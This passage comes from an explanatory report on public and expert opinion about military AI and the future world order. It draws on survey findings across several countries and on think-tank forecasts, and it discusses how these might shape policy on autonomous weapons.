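| Machines must never decide over life and death | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 | −0.1 |

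The third row shows that people with more confidence in the international order were slightly more favourable to military AI. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people who saw the order as failing would want military AI for protection. Perhaps those who trust international institutions also trust their own armed forces to use AI well, but the survey cannot test this. Because it was run only once, it also cannot show whether a collapse of the order would change anyone's mind.

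People who thought AI dangerous were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest a security dilemma as one explanation, since someone who believes AI is powerful and that other countries are building it may conclude their own country needs it too. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive.

Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries. Finns, who live beside Russia, and Taiwanese, who live beside China, each differed more among themselves than from people in the other countries surveyed. This is weak evidence against the idea that a country's place in the world order determines what its people will accept. But the survey left out Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, where fear of a neighbour or experience of war might matter more. Chinese respondents may also have been careful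 about what they told a pollster.

### What experts expect

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and forecasters in late 2024 for *Welcome to 2035* (2025). Seventy-one percent expected the United States to be the dominant military power in ten years. Just under half expected the world to be largely divided into American and Chinese blocs. These answers are compatible because a country can have the strongest military even if another leads a rival bloc.

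The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* surveyed more than 1,300 experts, asking what political order they expected over the coming decade. Sixty-eight percent chose a multipolar or fragmented order in which great and middle powers contest regional rules. Six percent expected the old American-led order to revive. "Multipolar or fragmented" covers both a world with five strong powers and one in which nobody is in charge, so the result doesn't show which of these the respondents expected.

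These experts are forecasting a world they have not seen, and many read the same reports and attend the same conferences, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of respondents. Lind still counts only two great powers.

### From opinion to policy

Public opinion is a poor guide to how governments vote. The British were the least willing of the nine publics to accept an autonomous system that kills, but their government declined to join the 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, that asked for a treaty mandate. Few voters choose a party for its policy on autonomous weapons, so ministers can usually follow their generals or their allies. Opinion could matter more if a visible disaster made the issue important in elections.

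Expert expectations may influence policy sooner, because officials share them. A Japanese or German planner who expects American protection to fade has reason to order drones and develop military AI now, since both take years to put into service. If enough allies did this, they would need American protection less, and their expectations would have helped make the world more multipolar.
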